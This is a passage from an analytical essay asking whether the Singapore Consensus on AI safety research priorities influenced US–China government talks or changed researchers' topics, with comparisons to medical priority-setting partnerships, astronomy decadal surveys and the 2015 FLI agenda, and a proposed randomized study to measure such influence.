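The texts may have influenced governments through the people involved. Xue Lan, a member of the Singapore steering committee, chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. He and the other Chinese members could have told officials that American scientists worried about the same problems and that the two sides could discuss them without giving away secrets. Such advice rarely leaves a public record, so the lack of citations in official statements is weak evidence that the texts had no influence.

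The case is weaker on the American side. No US federal employee contributed to the 2026 edition, and most AI safety researchers have their contacts outside the Treasury, which has led the talks. The scientists' dialogues and many other unofficial meetings also covered similar subjects, so if such contacts did influence the two governments, it would be very hard to tell how much of that influence came from Singapore.

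Trump and Xi discussed a dialogue in Beijing between 13 and 15 May. The second Singapore meeting began on 18 May, and the final text of the 2026 edition came out in July. Only the first edition, or drafts of the second, could therefore have influenced the decision to talk. The final text could still have influenced what officials discussed in the autumn.

There are also more obvious causes. AI agents had broken into real systems, and both governments worried about cyberattacks. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of campaigns to copy American models. Asia Times (2026) reported that managing the risks of advanced AI and protecting intellectual property were set to top the agenda in Washington, so American officials also had a commercial reason to raise AI. Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted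 the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

That explanation is self-serving, but the Consensus could have been unimportant even if the explanation is wrong. Two leaders who met three times in 2026 would probably have discussed AI even if no scientist had written an agenda. If the Consensus had set the terms, one might also expect the talks to cover ways to verify claims about AI systems, or the safety of open-weight models. The public accounts are mostly about alerts and human control, which officials could have chosen after reading the news.

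The connection is stronger for Singapore's own proposals. The same government hosted the scientists in May, received a text in July with a request for shared incident reporting, and proposed an incident-reporting pilot in October. Singapore may have wanted a pilot anyway, and the recent run of incidents gave every government a reason to want one. But Singapore's ministers had heard the scientific case directly, and in the Consensus they had a document that experts from both rival countries had helped write.

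## Whether agreed agendas change what researchers work on

The Singapore Consensus is an agenda for researchers. If it works, some of them should be studying problems they would not otherwise have studied. This change is much harder to observe than a new grant programme or a minister's speech.

### Five routes, and the traces they should leave

An agenda could change research in several ways, and each should leave different evidence behind.

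| Route | How it would work | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A funder uses the list to choose topics | Calls for proposals that name the agenda; money for topics the funder had not supported before |
| Problems for newcomers | A doctoral student finds a first topic on the list | First safety papers on listed topics, by people who can say where they got the idea |
| Respectability | A researcher tells a sceptical head of department that experts in both countries want the work | More grant applications and job advertisements on listed topics |
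| Contacts | People who meet in Singapore start working together | Joint papers by attendees who had never worked together |
| A text for officials | An official cites the agenda to defend a budget or a test | References in plans, budgets and standards |

Officials' references to an agenda are the easiest evidence of its influence to find. Representatives of Singapore's government promoted the 2025 edition in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, but it would be stronger evidence if officials in a country that had no part in the text used it to defend a budget.

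Joint papers are better evidence of contact than citations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses co-authorship to study research communities because citations are a noisy sign of how people received the work. But *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out that co-authorship is an indirect trace of policy and shows up only after a publication lag. Two people who met in Singapore in May 2026 may not publish together until 2027 or 2028.

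Respectability may leave no trace at all, since a head of department who approves a project rarely records what made the difference.

### Why growth on a listed topic proves little

The 2025 edition summarises research agendas that already existed. A student in Shanghai who starts work on interpretability may have found the topic in the Singapore text, in one of the agendas it draws on, or in a conversation with a supervisor, and the resulting paper would look the same in each case.

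Several of these documents also share authors. Stephen Casper helped write both Singapore editions and is in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The Singapore text also competes for readers with other agendas, such as Irregular's *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which came out in the same month as the 2026 edition. Unlike the Singapore text, *AI Security Priorities* proposes concrete projects and describes what success would look like for each priority, so a newcomer might find it easier to use.

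Growth in the number of papers on an agenda's topics can overstate the agenda's effect. Suppose researchers published 200 papers on the listed topics in the year before an agenda came out and 320 two years later, a rise of 60%. Meanwhile, papers on similar topics that the agenda left out rose from 100 to 150, or 50%. If the listed topics had also grown by 50%, there would have been 300 papers on them. General growth therefore accounts for 100 of the 120 extra papers, and the agenda for 20 at most.

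Even those 20 are doubtful, because a count of about 320 papers can easily vary by 18 or so through chance alone. The experts who wrote the agenda may also have listed topics they already expected to grow. The comparison can also underestimate the agenda's effect, because an agenda that drew people into AI safety in general would increase the number of papers in both groups.

### What is known about the Singapore text

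There appears to be no published study of whether the Singapore Consensus has changed what researchers work on. Nobody seems to have published a count of citations to the 2025 edition either, or a breakdown of them by reason or by whether the citing paper is Chinese or Western.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper about safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), cites the 2025 edition of the agenda. The citation shows that some researchers know the agenda, but doesn't by itself show that the agenda influenced their work.

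On the Chinese side, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for risks from the most capable models. Two of its authors, Yi Zeng and Jinyu Fan, contributed to the 2025 edition. The Singapore meeting could have encouraged them to build the tests. They are at least as likely to have gone to Singapore because they already worked on such risks, in which case the researchers influenced the agenda rather than the reverse.

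Several studies have measured what AI researchers publish, but none tests the effect of an agenda. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The share on AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Almost none of that rise can be due to the Singapore Consensus. The NeurIPS 2025 deadline was in mid-May, about a week after the Consensus's first edition came out, and most of the other conferences that year had closed submissions months earlier.

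*Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition of safety and finds about 600 safety papers at top conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. The number more than tripled, but safety's share of all papers rose only from about 9% to 12%, because AI research as a whole grew so fast. If the share had stayed at 9%, there would still have been about 1,500 safety papers in 2025, so general growth explains roughly 900 of the 1,400 extra papers.

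Future growth in research on agents will be especially hard to attribute to the Singapore Consensus. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) analysed about 80,814 conference papers from 2017 to 2025 and identified AI agents as one of the topics to watch between 2026 and 2028. As more researchers build agents, more will study how agents fail, whatever the 2026 edition recommends.

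A change in methods would be more informative. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. Few safety researchers seem to choose the slow, expensive field trials that both Singapore editions call for. If such trials became much more common after 2026, and the researchers running them cited the agenda as a reason, that would be fairly good evidence of influence.

### Medical research priorities

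Medicine has much more experience with agreed lists. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit organisation, has helped more than 200 partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians choose research priorities, usually for one condition at a time. Each partnership surveys people for unanswered questions, narrows these down to 20 or 30, and agrees on a top ten at a workshop. Members have to make hard choices in this process, which the Singapore contributors mostly avoided.

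In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) mainly asked what became of the partnerships' lists of research priorities. They interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships, and heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a listed priority or dropped a topic because it was not on a list. Researchers tended to use a top-ten list to strengthen the case for a study they already wanted to do.

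These interviews are the most direct evidence available on the question, but they are limited because only three of the interviewees were researchers who had worked with a list they had not helped to write. Some interviewees also said that having a topic listed gave researchers the confidence to keep applying for a grant. An agenda can therefore affect which studies get done without changing anyone's interests, since a researcher who would otherwise give up after two rejections may keep applying and do the study.

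The interviews are more informative about why lists fail. A partnership on cellulitis, a skin infection, had no charity to keep pressing for the research once the list was finished. One of its leaders had also worked on eczema, where a patient society did this. One funder invited proposals on a listed question without consulting the people who had written the question, and worded the call so badly that nobody could write a suitable proposal. Other calls drew a poor response because too few researchers had the skills or the interest. Seven years after a partnership published its priorities for Lyme disease, whose chronic form is controversial among doctors, no British study had addressed any of those priorities.

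In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance…*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) compared 452 studies from 30 funders, worth almost £113 million, with 23 priorities for childhood cancer. Studies that addressed the top priority, more effective and kinder treatments, received £94.2 million, though some of them also addressed other priorities. Five priorities received nothing, including making hospital a better experience, which children and young people had ranked first.

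All 452 studies matched at least one priority, but a priority as broad as better treatments covers most of what cancer researchers would do anyway. Many items on the Singapore list are just as broad, so a funder could report that all its AI safety grants matched the Consensus without having changed any of its decisions.

Bish and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect of the list, and their data can't show it. The grants start in January 2020, before the partnership had collected most of its suggestions, and the study has no comparison with childhood cancer research in a country without a list. They also describe two reviews of palliative care grants, and the later one comes closer to a before-and-after test. By 2023 some money had gone to the 11 top priorities, but the first of them, care outside working hours, was only ninth in direct funding.

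A network of children's emergency doctors in Britain and Ireland had much better results. It published its first list of priorities in 2015, after gathering 60 questions from its members. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of them, and some of the results changed national guidelines. The network wrote the list, ran the studies and reported the success, so its members may have listed what they already intended to do. Still, planning together probably helped them recruit enough patients at enough hospitals.

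The Singapore contributors are similar to those doctors, because many of them work at laboratories that could do the research they asked for. Contributors' own studies should therefore be the easiest follow-up work to find but the weakest evidence that the agenda changed anything.

### Ranked telescopes

American astronomers have the best-known system for turning a list of priorities into large projects. About every ten years since the 1960s, a committee of the US National Academies has surveyed the field and recommended what to build. In 2001 the committee ranked a successor to the Hubble Space Telescope first among major projects and estimated its cost at $1 billion. NASA launched it as the James Webb Space Telescope in December 2021, at about ten times that cost before adjusting for inflation. In 2010 the committee ranked first among large ground-based projects the survey telescope now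 at the Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025.

The surveys do not always succeed. Constellation-X, an X-ray observatory also on the 2001 list, never flew. NASA had been studying a successor to Hubble for years before the 2001 survey, so the committee didn't invent the project. The committee's support probably mattered most when costs rose and some members of Congress wanted to cancel the telescope.

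The Singapore Consensus lacks two features of the decadal surveys in US astronomy. NASA and the National Science Foundation pay for the surveys because they want advice on what to fund. Astronomers also depend on a few very expensive instruments. Once a government has built a telescope, thousands of astronomers plan their work around what it can observe, including many who would have ranked something else first.

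Most AI safety research needs no such instrument, so a ranking would influence it less. The closest equivalent might be a large computing cluster for safety experiments, or secure access to closed models. If governments paid for either, the rules on who could use it and for what would probably influence researchers more than any agenda's wording.

### The 2015 agenda and its grants

AI safety's own precedent is a document on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, which the Future of Life Institute published with an open letter in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico. It covered verification, security and control, among other topics, as well as research on law and economics. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the version that later appeared in a journal, and Russell and Tegmark went on to join the Singapore committee.

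Within days of the letter, Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift for this kind of research. The institute received almost 300 applications, and in July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. This was a lot of money for a field that had very little, and some academics probably did their first safety research with it.

It is hard to say how much the document itself contributed. Musk had attended the conference, so the money and the priorities came out of the same meetings. Russell received one of the grants but would surely have worked on the subject without it. Interest in AI risk was also growing for other reasons, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the year before. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published a paper with five concrete safety problems, which gave newcomers another place to start.

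Comparing what unsuccessful applicants proposed with what they went on to study could show whether the grants changed what researchers work on. The grants changed little if most of these applicants did the proposed research anyway, and a great deal if most moved to other subjects. No one seems to have made this comparison.

The Singapore text came with only an invitation to funders, whereas the 2015 agenda had a donor almost immediately and a call for proposals soon afterwards.

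### What else decides a researcher's topic

Companies employ many of the best-paid safety researchers, and they have commercial reasons to prefer some problems. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 AI papers from 2020 to 2025. It finds that research on preference alignment, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, grew very fast, to more than 200 papers a year by 2025. Companies would have paid for this work without an agenda because it improves their products. They have much less reason to pay for a trial that might delay a chatbot's release by showing that it harms lonely users. An agenda can add the most on subjects like this, where it also meets the most resistance.

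Access limits what researchers outside AI companies can study. A university group can retrain an open-weight model to see whether its safeguards survive, but it can't study a company's internal AI supervisors without the company's permission. The 2026 edition names both topics as priorities, but outside researchers will probably publish far more papers on the first. That difference would mostly reflect which models they could get, rather than which problem the contributors cared about more.

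Funders told Staley and colleagues that a priority list was only one of many influences on their decisions, along with their organisation's mission, the opinions of review panels and the money available. One funder said that another organisation was often best placed to fund a listed topic. Representatives of 16 cancer funders who met Bish's team mostly thought that they were already funding what they should, which is easy to keep thinking when a priority list is long and unranked.

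An agenda that guides researchers can also steer them away from topics it omits. Silva argues that a definition of safety centred on weapons, hacking and loss of control has marginalised racial harm, and reports that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The count is low partly because the study classified papers mainly about discrimination as ethics rather than safety. But the concern is reasonable, and it applies to any list of priorities that funders take seriously.

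### A study that could settle the question

The strongest design would be a randomized experiment with new doctoral students in AI who have not yet chosen a topic. One group would receive the next Singapore agenda and an introduction to scientists who work on the problems it lists, and the other would receive a general reading list on AI safety. Two years later, assessors who didn't know which group each student was in would classify each student's research.

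A common rule of thumb gives the number of students needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average share of students who choose a listed topic, and *d* is the difference in that share between the groups. If 20% would choose a listed topic without the agenda and 30% would with it, then *p* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.10, so each group needs about 300 students. Separate estimates for China and the West would require about 1,200 students in all. Many universities could share the work of running a study that large.

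A third group could receive the agenda and a chance at a small grant to work on a listed topic. This would separate the effect of the text from the effect of money, which nobody can do for 2015. Some students in the comparison group would read the agenda anyway, since it is public, so the experiment would probably underestimate the agenda's influence.

Established researchers won't let anyone assign their reading, so studying them requires a different method. The organisers in Singapore could keep a record of topics that almost made it into the text. Comparing these with the topics that only just got in would be fairer than comparing listed topics with whatever else people published. Analysts should measure each topic's share of all AI papers, in Chinese as well as English, and date each paper by when it was submitted. Two people should independently classify part of the sample. In the childhood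 cancer study, two researchers did this for a fifth of the grants and agreed on 88% of them.

A meeting's effect on contacts between researchers needs a separate test, because people who attend the same meeting tend to know one another already. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares links between countries with those in randomly rearranged networks, and counts a link as significant if it differs from the random result by more than two standard deviations. The same method could show whether attendees wrote more joint US–China papers than chance would predict. Comparing attendees with people who accepted an invitation but could not travel would help show whether the meeting itself led to the joint papers.

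Before the next edition comes out, someone should ask researchers and funders what they plan to work on or fund, because people who have already read an agenda may remember their earlier plans as closer to it than they were.
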